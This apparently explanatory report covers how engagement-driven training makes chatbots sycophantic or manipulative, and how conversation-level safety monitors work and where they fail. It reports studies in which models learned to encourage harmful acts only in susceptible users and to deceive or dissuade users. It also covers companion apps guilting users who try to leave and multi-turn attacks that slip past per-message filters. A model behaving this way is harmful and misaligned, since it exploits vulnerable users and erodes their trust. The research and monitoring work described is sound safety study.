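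The company can also train the model with a reward, which is a numerical score for each reply. The score may be based on users' thumbs-up ratings, conversation length or retention (the share of users who come back). Unlike example replies, which show the model what to write, a reward reinforces any kind of reply that scores well, including kinds the developers never considered.

### How a comforting reply can outscore a safer one

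Suppose a user writes, "You're the only one who understands me. I'm done with my sister." One possible reply promises that the companion will always be there. Another is just as friendly, but asks what happened and encourages the user to talk to her sister again. The company scores each reply for user approval and for safety, then combines the two:

reward = (1 − *w*) × approval + *w* × safety

Here *w* is the weight that the company gives to safety. The scores in the table are invented.

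| Reply | Approval | Safety | Reward if *w* = 0.4 | Reward if *w* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises to always be there | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Encourages contact with the sister | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

When safety has a weight of 0.4, the safer reply scores higher. At 0.2, the comforting reply scores higher, even though the replies are the same and safety still counts toward the score.

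Even a small difference in reward can change the model a lot. *Beware of Your Po!* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives a standard formula for the ideal result of such training, in which each reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(reward/β). A larger β keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. Suppose the model originally gave the comforting reply 20% of the time and the safer one 80%. With *w* at 0.2, the comforting reply's reward is higher by 0.1, which would raise its share to 65% if β were 0.05 and to 97% if β were 0.02.

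The approval score also leaves out what happens later. If the user stops seeing her sister, she may spend more evenings with the chatbot, and a reward based on retention would count that as a success.

### Training on what users like

Chai's developers published an early example of training for engagement. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) used signals from users' behaviour to train a reward model, which scores how engaging a reply is likely to be. The chatbot wrote candidate replies, and the system rejected those with low scores. In tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30% for a chatbot built on GPT-J, a small open model.

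The reward model filtered the replies without retraining the chatbot, so a safety test of the chatbot's model alone would have missed the effect. Longer conversations aren't necessarily worse, though, and these figures don't show whether the chosen replies were less safe.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, a small model that already had safety training, on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy-style chatbot that they wanted to take drugs, steal or commit violence, and rated it highly if it supported them. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage these users.

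Few real users would reward such replies, so the researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users susceptible. Their background text implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The other 98% seemed independent and didn't reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and respond appropriately to everyone else. The result held even when the text didn't state that the susceptible users were gullible.

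A companion app's stored memories could supply similar cues about real people. Ratings from paid annotators carry less of this risk, because the model usually has no information about the annotator, so it can't tailor its replies to that person.

Even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though they improved the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In a travel-booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead.

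The experiment shows that targeting can arise from a few users' feedback, but not how often this would happen with real users' ratings, because the researchers chose what the simulated users would reward.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT, a general assistant, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company completed the rollout on a Friday, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

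The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It didn't say how much each change contributed. In the invented example, lowering the safety weight from 0.4 to 0.2 weakens the safety signal in the same way.

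Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI sided with the users. User approval was therefore part of both the training and the final check, so a model that had learned to please people would do well in both.

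OpenAI admitted in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all (quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*). Ratings do have a use, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. OpenAI did not rule out using them, but promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

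### Warmth and wrong answers

A model can also become more sycophantic without any reward from users. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 shared ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies to sound warmer while keeping the content the same. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations and tested each model before and after fine-tuning on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

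The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The 7.4-point average is a better summary than the range of 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract, because the average increase was below 9 points on all four tasks.

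The Oxford Internet Institute's 2026 summary of the study uses the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack as an example. Most models call it a hoax, but a warm model might start its answer with "Coughing is an interesting response when someone is experiencing a heart attack".

To test whether warmth itself was responsible, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten in a cold style. These models were about as accurate as the originals or better, which suggests that the extra training alone hadn't caused the errors.

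Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) later disputed this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They used nearly ten times as many conversations from the same source and trained one version of each model on the original replies, with their tone unchanged. That version did about as badly as the warm one. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on common falsehoods fell from 74% to 65% in both versions. They blame the mismatch between the casual conversations used for training and the factual tests.

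The two control experiments conflict, perhaps partly because they used different amounts of training. Training on a much larger set of conversations could make a model forget more in general, which could hide a smaller effect of tone.

Shi and colleagues' second experiment suggests that warmth still has a drawback. They trained models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test tasks more closely. One version was warm throughout. The other adapted its tone to the situation, with direct answers for maths, firm ones where the user was wrong, professional ones for medicine and warm ones for emotional support. The table shows how often each model stayed honest on a test that pressures it to contradict the answers it gives when asked neutrally.

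| Model | Before training | Warm throughout | Adaptive tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3 8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 55% | 62% |

The test has only 125 questions, so the gap between the last two columns for DeepSeek-R1 could easily be due to chance. The gaps for the other two models are wider and harder to attribute to chance. Warmth seems to do less damage when the model uses it selectively.

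However, adaptive training didn't eliminate sycophancy. On a separate test where the model must choose whether or not to agree with the user, Llama agreed about 90% of the time, down from 96% before the training.

Both studies used general-purpose models and mostly asked them factual questions. A companion chatbot's most important answers are often about the user's own life, and warmth could do more or less harm there. Ibrahim and colleagues report early evidence that their warm models were also too quick to affirm users who asked for personal advice.

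### Role-play training and refusals

Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models refused openly harmful requests about as often as the originals. A company that checked only refusals would have found nothing wrong. The researchers had deliberately kept refusals among the training examples, which may have helped the models keep refusing.

Training on role play can do more damage. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3 8B on each of 95 characters. On AdvBench, the collection of harmful requests that Ibrahim and colleagues also used, the average refusal rate fell from 98% to 75%. The drop tended to be larger for more villainous characters, but models playing friendly characters could also be unsafe. In one example, a model playing the hero of *Kung Fu Panda* used his playful tone to justify harmful actions.

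Zhao and colleagues then tried to keep the model in character without losing its refusals. For each role, they compared two versions of the model, one told to play the character and one also given unsafe instructions. If a training example fitted the unsafe version better, they treated it as risky. Fine-tuning penalised the model for departing from its original behaviour on the risky examples but let it learn freely from the rest.

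They tested this method on ten characters and three collections of harmful requests. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced Llama's average refusal rate from 95% to 73%, while the new method kept it at 87%. The role-play scores were almost identical, at 26.6 and 26.9. On two other models, the method also recovered more than half of the lost refusals. So much of the damage came from how the developers trained the character, and they could have avoided it without making the character less convincing.

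These are small models from 2024, and the tests measured only refusals of harmful requests, not relational harm.

### Pleading when the user says goodbye

Some of the replies that keep people talking contain nothing false or prohibited. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye. The researchers did this 200 times on each of six apps and judged whether the chatbot's reply to the goodbye was manipulative.

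| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Companion apps responded to an average of 37.4% of goodbyes with a tactic to keep the user from leaving, excluding Flourish, a wellness app. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included claiming to exist only for the user, hinting at something interesting still to come, and role-playing physical restraint. A filter for prohibited content would pass most of these replies because they use ordinary language, such as "You're leaving already?"

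The researchers also had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Participants sent an average of 0.23 further messages after a neutral farewell, compared with 3.6 when the companion replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they left. Every other tactic also kept people talking longer than the neutral farewell did.

Curiosity explained why participants stayed after the "one more thing" reply, and with several other tactics they wrote back partly out of anger. Among those who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. Neither enjoyment nor guilt seemed to keep people in the conversation, though guilt might matter more in a relationship that has lasted months, which this experiment couldn't test.

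In a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues showed each of 1,137 people one of the replies and asked about their reactions. Claims of neglect and role-played restraint made people more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it, which suggests that companies have a commercial reason to remove those tactics. The "one more thing" reply had no such effect, even though it had kept people talking the longest, so a company that watched only engagement and complaints would probably keep it.

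The audit can't show that any company designed these replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose popular characters, and users write many of the characters on such platforms. A model may also have learned clingy goodbyes from fiction. Chai had published its method of selecting replies for engagement, yet it had the lowest rate of the five apps whose chatbots tried to keep users from leaving, so engagement training alone doesn't explain the differences. Whatever the cause, a company can find the behaviour with the same simple test and instruct or train the model to let people leave.

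### Evidence that companions help

The main argument for warm companions is that they relieve loneliness. Earlier work by De Freitas and colleagues, which included a week of daily conversations with a GPT-4 companion, found that companions can reduce loneliness and that feeling heard accounts for much of the benefit. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots respond to emotional dependence, cites two studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did.

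Other research links chatbot companionship with more loneliness on average, but lonely people may be more likely to use a companion. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users twice, with 439 people completing the second survey. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, which the researchers attribute to less contact with other people. Following people over time makes the order of events clearer, but something else, such as a breakup or illness, could still have caused both the chatbot use and the reduced contact.

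Both sets of findings could be true, because talking to a chatbot may comfort someone in the moment but displace friends over a year. Some users also report both effects at once. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research by Liu and colleagues that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely but also had more problematic use. A satisfaction rating would be a poor guide to safety for this group, since they could be pleased with a chatbot they had trouble leaving.

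*Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) argues that such dependence predictably results from designing for warmth and continued engagement. This is plausible, but the argument doesn't separate the two. The one-week benefit that De Freitas and colleagues found came from people feeling heard, and a chatbot can make people feel heard without discouraging them from leaving.

### Which conflicts a company can avoid

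Some findings suggest that a chatbot can be both warm and safe. In the test by Brewster and colleagues, paediatricians rated general assistants higher than companions for both empathy and appropriate advice. Flourish offered emotional support and did not plead with the user in any of 200 attempts to leave. Unlike the other five apps, it had no paid extras when the researchers tested it, but one app is too few to establish that its business model made the difference.

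Companies have some reason to worry about overcorrecting. Nomi's developer said it didn't want to censor its chatbot, and Meta counts preachiness as a fault. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over several turns, provides some support for this concern. It found that eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were often sycophantic but rarely cold. Adding an instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but more replies were cold or paternalistic, and about half of these new failures were severe.

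Shi and colleagues found that prompts asking for warmth in response to feelings and directness on facts worked better than asking for warmth everywhere. With GPT-4o mini, asking for warmth everywhere reduced accuracy on general knowledge from 73% to 62%, while the selective prompt scored highest of all the prompts they tried.

A companion's users often express feelings and raise factual questions in the same message. Someone who writes "I feel awful on these pills and I want to stop" is expressing a feeling and raising a medical question, so the reply has to comfort them without endorsing the plan. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, and rewarding warmth and accuracy together, but they consider it an open question whether this can fully preserve both.

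Some conflict will remain even with better training, because users who want agreement may give lower ratings to replies that withhold it, even kind ones. The company can decide how much those ratings count. It also has to be careful about changing a companion that people already depend on, because even a change made for safety can hurt the people it is meant to protect. *Irresponsible Counselors* cites research by Laestadius and colleagues in which Replika users described intense loss after its maker abruptly altered their companions.

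## Monitoring risk across a whole conversation

Better training can reduce these failures but probably won't eliminate them. A filter that scores messages one at a time misses any risk that builds up gradually. A conversation-level monitor is a guardrail that scores the course of a conversation instead. Developers have tried several designs, which differ mainly in what they keep from earlier messages.

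### Low-risk messages in an unsafe conversation

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, call the problem Conversational Risk Accumulation. They treat a conversation as a series of turns, *t*₁ to *t*ₙ. An ordinary filter gives each turn a risk score *g*(*t*ᵢ) between 0 and 1 without using the earlier turns. A conversation shows risk accumulation if it meets three conditions:

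1. The conversation as a whole violates the safety policy.
2. Every turn scores below the filter's threshold τ, so the highest *g*(*t*ᵢ) is less than τ.
3. Some scoring function *G*, which also receives the earlier turns, reaches its own threshold θ at least once.

The third condition is meant to ensure that the history reveals the danger, but a function that gave every conversation the maximum score would satisfy it. A useful monitor also has to score safe conversations below θ, which is much harder.

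Suppose a user's messages about work, sleep and medication score 0.2, 0.3, 0.35, 0.4 and 0.3 for risk. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 lets them all through. A simple monitor could keep a running score by multiplying the old total by 0.8, so that older messages gradually count less, and adding the new message's score. It could raise an alarm when the running score passes, say, 0.9.

| Message | Score, user at risk | Running score, user at risk | Running score, harmless user who always scores 0.2 |
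|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.40 | **0.97** | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 1.08 | 0.67 |
| 11 | | | **0.91** |

The monitor flags the user at risk at message 4, but it also flags the harmless user at message 11. After *k* messages, the harmless user's running score is 1 − 0.8^*k*, which passes 0.9 in any conversation that is long enough. The monitor therefore flags harmless users for having long conversations, which are normal with a companion chatbot.

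One repair is to subtract an allowance for ordinary conversation, say 0.25 per message, and never let the total fall below zero. Without the 0.8 multiplier, the user at risk reaches 0.30 at message 4, while the harmless user stays at zero. But someone with a long-standing low mood whose messages always score 0.3 would also reach 0.30, at message 6. The right allowance depends on what is normal for each user, so the product can set it only if it keeps a record of that user.

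### Tracking drift and accumulation

Mishra and colleagues built a monitor that reduces each turn to a few numbers and tracks how they change. It uses three main signals:

- **Drift** measures how far the conversation has moved from its starting topic.
- **Information accumulation** measures how much the model has disclosed about particular people, organisations and places, with more weight on sensitive details.
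- **The compliance gradient** measures whether the model's refusals and hedges have become rarer, by default over the last six turns.

The compliance gradient seems well suited to cases like the psychiatrist character on Character.AI that gradually stopped warning a tester about changing her medication. But that change took about 90 messages, and a six-turn window would contain very little of it.

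The researchers tested the monitor on CRA-Bench, a set of 1,200 synthetic eight-turn conversations. Half are attacks, such as a prohibited request split into innocent-looking questions. The other half are harmless conversations on matching topics. The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a system gives a randomly chosen unsafe conversation a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. A perfect system has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

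Adding up the three signals with fixed weights gave an AUROC of only 0.60. CRA-Net, a small neural network that learns to combine the signals from turn to turn, reached 0.993. When the researchers used GPT-4o mini to paraphrase the benchmark's stock sentences, CRA-Net fell to 0.829, so it had partly memorised the wording. A variant trained to ignore the type of attack scored 0.919 on both the original and paraphrased benchmarks.

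Even this variant did poorly on unfamiliar attacks. The researchers expanded the benchmark to five types of attack and left each type out of training in turn. AUROC on the missing type averaged 0.647, but for split-up requests it was 0.259, much worse than guessing. A company therefore couldn't expect a monitor trained on these attacks to recognise a character that isolates someone from their family.

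Mishra and colleagues also found the mistake from the running-score example in real data. In CoSafe, an existing collection of test conversations, every gradual attack had three turns and every other conversation had one, so counting turns separated them perfectly. When the researchers compared the same attacks with harmless three-turn chats, the fixed-weight score had an AUROC of 0.083, meaning it nearly always ranked the harmless chat as more dangerous. The harmless chats covered more varied topics, and the drift signal counted this variety as risk. Companion users often wander from dinner to work to a dream they had, so drift from the opening topic would be a poor warning sign in their conversations.

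#### From synthetic attacks to human-written ones

To test whether CRA-Net generalized, the researchers ran it on 750 human-written attacks and 222 ordinary chats, each three turns long. CRA-Net had been trained only on synthetic conversations, but its AUROC was 0.919, and the variant's was 0.929. A small version of Llama Guard 3 scored 0.695. Qwen3Guard, which processed the full transcript and had not been trained on CRA-Bench, scored highest at 0.997.

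Part of this success may have come from the choice of test data. The attacks and the ordinary chats came from different sources, and the researchers had removed chats with unsafe keywords from the ordinary set, so differences in style or vocabulary may have made the attacks easier to detect. The paper also reports that Qwen3Guard has an AUROC above 0.95 but would have to flag every ordinary chat to catch 90% of the attacks. These figures are incompatible, so at least one must be wrong.

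Even if the 0.997 is right, it is little evidence that a guard model can detect relational harm, which Qwen3Guard never correctly identified in the *CompanionSafe* tests. A model can be excellent at recognising gradual attempts to obtain prohibited content and still miss a character that gradually takes control of a relationship.

A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee a usable alarm, because the company still has to choose a threshold. At the threshold the researchers had set on synthetic data, CRA-Net caught only 20.7% of the human-written attacks, while flagging 1.8% of the ordinary chats. The variant was so sensitive to the threshold that it flagged all of 1,000 ordinary chats at 0.476 and none at 0.492.

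CRA-Net's main attraction is its small size, about 52,000 parameters, which lets it score an eight-turn conversation in a fifth of a millisecond. But calculating the signals took 73 milliseconds per turn for eight-turn conversations and 1.7 seconds per turn for 128-turn ones, because the software recalculated them over the whole conversation each time. The small Llama Guard 3 processed a full eight-turn transcript in 84 milliseconds, so this implementation of CRA-Net saves little time.

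In principle, a product could discard the transcript and keep only the numbers and the record of disclosed details, but that record would still contain names, employers and locations. Mishra and colleagues did not test the system on companion conversations.

### Giving a guard model the transcript

A simpler design is to give a guard model the earlier conversation along with the newest message. Farinhas and colleagues built MindGuard, Sword Health's mental-health filter, this way. It labels the user's latest message as safe, a sign of self-harm risk, or a sign of risk to others. The history gives it a better chance of distinguishing a memory of an old suicide attempt from a current plan.

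MindGuard needs to store only the chat history, but a model with 4 or 8 billion parameters has to reprocess it with every new message. To test MindGuard, psychologists played patients in 25-minute chats with a therapy chatbot, and other psychologists labelled 1,134 of the user messages. At a setting that caught 90% of the unsafe messages, the larger MindGuard wrongly flagged 3.1% of the safe ones, compared with 6.6% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. Only about 42 messages were unsafe, so missing two more would lower the share caught by about five percentage points.

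Farinhas and colleagues also tested whether MindGuard improved a chatbot's behaviour. They ran 725 conversations in which a simulated patient began with something ordinary, such as stress at work, and introduced explicit crisis content at a preset turn. When MindGuard flagged a message, the system instructed the chatbot to respond to the risk. With GLM-4.6 as the chatbot, the smaller version of MindGuard reduced the share of crises that received no immediate safety response from 25.1% to 7.6%. GLM-4.6 also judged the results and had labelled MindGuard's training data, so the judge and MindGuard may make some of the same mistakes.

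This test is good evidence that MindGuard can recognise a crisis after several turns of ordinary conversation. It is weaker evidence that MindGuard can detect risk that builds up across messages, because the message that introduced the crisis was usually dangerous on its own. A harder test would use only messages that each score low for risk on their own.

MindGuard also scores only what the user writes. It could detect that a user has become suicidal, but it isn't designed to detect that the chatbot keeps making them feel guilty for logging off. The separate monitor in Ash likewise receives the user's text but not the chatbot's replies, according to Stamatis and colleagues. CompanionGuard, the filter trained on relational harm, evaluates the replies instead. Farinhas and colleagues tested MindGuard on therapy-style conversations, so its performance on companion chats is unknown.

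#### False alarms over an evening

The monitor runs on every message, so a false-alarm rate of 3.1% per message adds up over a conversation. If the monitor's errors were independent, a safe user who sent 20 messages in an evening would have about a 47% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. In practice, the errors probably cluster in certain conversations. Fewer users would then trigger false alarms, but those who did would trigger them repeatedly, perhaps because they often talk about grief or an old trauma.

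The false-alarm rate may also be higher among people who discuss their feelings. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes another classifier for mental-health chats, which caught 88% of risks in each of two tests on single texts. It wrongly flagged about 2% of the safe texts in a general collection of prompts and about 6% in a collection of Reddit posts about mental health. The samples were small, so the true gap could be narrower. Many companion conversations probably resemble the Reddit posts more than the general prompts, so a company should measure false alarms on conversations like those its users have.

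If risks were as rare as OpenAI estimates for suicidal thinking on ChatGPT, only about 1.4% of MindGuard's alarms would be real.

#### Long transcripts

Language-model monitors can have the same trouble with long text as the chatbots they check. MindGuard's training examples contained at most 4,096 tokens (the pieces of words that a model processes), or roughly 3,000 English words. One evening's conversation could reach that length with twenty user messages and twenty replies averaging 75 words each. MindGuard may work on longer text, but the model card for the smaller version, *MindGuard 4B*, warns that performance may vary with very long conversations.

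Guard models differ greatly in how well they handle full transcripts. In *Defensive M2S*, Kim (2026) trained three of them on full conversations and tested them on dialogues in which a user tries to get around a model's safety training over several turns. NVIDIA's Nemotron caught 99.0% of the attacks, Llama Guard 3 caught 75.1%, and Qwen3Guard caught 54.9%.

Kim then shortened the conversations to lists of only the user's messages, which cut the average input from about 3,200 tokens to about 175. Qwen3Guard's recall rose to 93.8% with the best list format, but Nemotron's fell to 87.8% and Llama Guard's to 24.5%. These figures cover only recall, so a model could have improved by flagging more of everything. Still, the results suggest that a company can't assume that more history helps or that a shorter version will preserve what matters.

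Deleting the replies would be especially risky for a companion chatbot, because relational harm often occurs in them.

### Counting risky behaviour by the chatbot

Another option is to monitor the chatbot's behaviour without trying to determine the user's state of mind. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a paper from Microsoft, chose eight behaviours that could plausibly lead to psychological harm:

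- claiming to be conscious
- claiming human experiences, such as a childhood
- claiming to have a physical body
- claiming to have emotions
- encouraging attachment by asking the user to stay for the chatbot's sake
- presenting itself as a replacement for human relationships
- promising unconditional agreement
- helping the user invade someone else's privacy

Most of these may be harmless when they happen once, so the researchers propose counting them over time. The product would need to store only a set of labels for each reply, not what the user wrote.

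To keep costs down, a simple classifier screens every reply and passes likely cases to an LLM judge. The system records a behaviour only if the two agree. On test replies labelled by a person, this cascade had an average F1 of 0.79 across the eight behaviours, with precision of 0.86 and recall of 0.76. The judge alone did no better, with an F1 of 0.77.

The cascade saves more judge calls when the behaviours are rarer. It needed 73% fewer calls than judging everything in the test data, which contained many examples of the behaviours, and 97.1% fewer on WildChat, a broad collection of real conversations with general assistants.

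In the WildChat results, the cascade flagged 1.5% of replies, while the judge alone flagged 0.4%. The cascade can flag only replies that the judge also flags, so its rate shouldn't be higher. Variation between runs of the judge seems unlikely to explain so large a gap, so a company shouldn't use these figures to estimate how many alarms to expect.

Akpinar and colleagues tested the system on a companion product, using 7,637 Replika replies that users had posted on Reddit. From a sample of 100 flagged cases, they estimated that about 76% of the cascade's flags were correct. They couldn't measure recall because nobody had labelled the replies that the system didn't flag.

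Role play caused particular trouble. The judge alone flagged 26.7% of Replika's replies as claiming a physical body, and most of those contained actions between asterisks, such as sitting down or giving a hug. The researchers had left role play out of the training data and could not tell how many of these flags were wrong. A companion with an invented childhood and a human name would probably trigger several of the labels every day. For such a product, claims of emotion or a body may be weak evidence of risk, while pleading with the user to stay or presenting itself as better than their friends would be stronger evidence.

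#### Runs of flagged replies

The researchers also applied the cascade to 6,237 replies from *DelusionEval*. When one reply encouraged attachment, the next was about seven times as likely to do so as an average reply. This fits Mehta and colleagues' finding that a chatbot's delusional replies make further ones more likely. But the figure would also be high if some conversations simply contained far more of this behaviour throughout.

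Runs of flagged replies could still be a better basis for an alarm than isolated ones, but setting the alarm sensibly would require knowing which patterns precede harm. Akpinar and colleagues had no data on what later happened to the users, and they state that a detection is not evidence that anyone was hurt.

Monitoring only the chatbot's replies also misses harms of omission, such as Replika's cheerful answer to the user who disclosed a plan to die. The system has nothing to count when a warning is missing.

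*EmoAgent* (2025) describes a monitor for AI characters that focuses more on the user. One component detects signs of distress, another identifies distorted thinking, and a third suggests how to guide the conversation. A manager combines their output into advice for the character, meant to fit its personality. This could catch a user's decline that monitoring replies alone would miss, but it requires the product to analyse the user's emotions continuously.

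### Carrying a warning into the next chat

All of these systems can lose information when the user starts a new conversation. Farinhas and colleagues acknowledge that MindGuard doesn't track risk across sessions. In 2025 OpenAI was still researching this problem for ChatGPT. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the solution OpenAI adopted, called safety summaries.

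A safety summary is a short factual note about something in an earlier conversation that could matter in a rare, high-risk situation. A separate model trained for safety reasoning writes it. ChatGPT uses the note only when it is relevant to a serious concern about suicide, self-harm or harm to others. Suppose someone discloses suicidal thoughts on Monday and asks an ambiguous question about medication on Wednesday. The note gives the model a reason to answer more carefully, even though Wednesday's conversation looks ordinary.

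OpenAI tested the updates on conversations designed to be difficult. The table shows how much the share of safe responses increased. The single-conversation figures come from a wider set of changes to the model's policies and training, so they don't measure the effect of the summaries.

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Long single conversations | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

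OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, which makes these figures hard to interpret. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The first would still leave 70% of the difficult cases without a safe response.

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because the model may rely on a mistaken summary in several later chats. If a user writes a story about a suicidal character and the summary attributes the character's feelings to the user, the model could start giving oddly cautious answers to ordinary questions. OpenAI reports that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary responses with and without the summaries. That is reassuring about the average chat, but it doesn't measure the false-alarm rate, and the average could easily hide a small group of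 wrongly flagged users.

OpenAI ran these tests itself, on a general assistant. It also doesn't report what the summaries cost to run, though they require an extra model and some storage. On a companion app with many characters, someone may tell one character about suicidal thoughts and then open a chat with another. To be useful, a summary would have to be shared with every character the user talks to, including those written by other users. The user may not expect this, and might confide less if they found out.

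### How much to keep about a user

A note that someone was suicidal last month is among the most sensitive information an app could hold. OpenAI says it keeps safety summaries for a limited time but doesn't say how long. Deleting notes after a few days reduces the damage from a leak or a mistake, but the company then can't detect a decline that takes months. Keeping them for a year lets it compare the user's present mood with their usual one, but someone who has recovered may continue to get answers meant for a person in crisis.

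Akpinar and colleagues recommend encrypting the detection results, restricting access to them and deleting them once they are no longer needed for monitoring. They also prefer to analyse only the chatbot's replies. This protects users' privacy only partly, because a companion's replies often repeat what the user has disclosed, as in "I'm so sorry your husband hit you again."

They also advise against using the detections to judge specific users. This makes their system better suited to finding a character or model version that has started to behave badly than to finding a person who needs help. To reach that person, a company has to link the warning signs to an individual account, and therefore hold sensitive information about them.

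## What the product does once a risk is detected

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, killed himself. He first used ChatGPT, a general assistant, for schoolwork and later confided in it. His parents allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but that the company never ended a session. According to the excerpt of the complaint in Tech Policy Press, 181 of those messages scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%.

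Adam's family also argues that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations, since it already used similar technology to block requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In October 2025, the family added an allegation that OpenAI had relaxed its self-harm safeguards in the months before Adam's death (Ostrovsky, Time, 2025).

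OpenAI denies responsibility. Its lawyers say that ChatGPT directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). They also say that he had been suicidal for years before he used ChatGPT, and that he told it people close to him had ignored his requests for help. A lawyer for the family told PolitiFact that OpenAI was disingenuous to shift the blame, because ChatGPT had also given Adam instructions and encouraged him on his last night.

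No court has decided between these accounts. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 lawsuits, including the Raines', be coordinated so that one court could handle their shared evidence and legal questions (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen suits. Plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, and the litigation could last for years (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In December the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026).

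Detecting a risk doesn't protect the user unless the product responds adequately. The two sides' figures in the case are compatible, because ChatGPT could have referred Adam to help 100 times and still continued every flagged conversation. The dispute is therefore over whether the response was adequate, and a count of referrals can't settle that. If ChatGPT also gave him instructions and discouraged him from telling his parents in those same conversations, as they allege, a helpline number would have done little to offset the harm.

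The scores suggest that a product should respond mildly to weak signs of risk and more firmly to strong ones. If ChatGPT had ended the session at every flag, it would have cut Adam off up to 377 times. If it had acted only above 90% confidence, it would have acted on 23 messages and done nothing about the other 354.

### Nine possible responses

Developers have used or proposed at least nine responses. The table gives the usual trigger for each and examples of its use.

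| Response | Usual trigger | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline banner | A filter score or keyword | Claude, Character.AI, Chai |
| Refusal | A filter score, or the model's own training | Gemini, Chai |
| Careful reply in character | The model or a monitor recognises a risk | *EmoAgent*, a research design |
| Leaving the character | The model or a monitor recognises a risk | No published protocol from a major companion app |
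| Another model | A sensitive message or a user's age | ChatGPT; Character.AI's former teen version |
| A pause | The length of a session | ChatGPT's reminders to take a break |
| Notice to a parent or trusted contact | Signs of acute distress | ChatGPT, for parents of teenagers |
| Human review | A possible serious threat, or a user report | ChatGPT |
| Emergency services | An imminent threat to other people | ChatGPT |

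Most of the published evidence concerns the first two responses and the quality of the model's own reply. Companies have disclosed that the other responses exist but have said very little about whether they help.

### What clinicians ask of a reply

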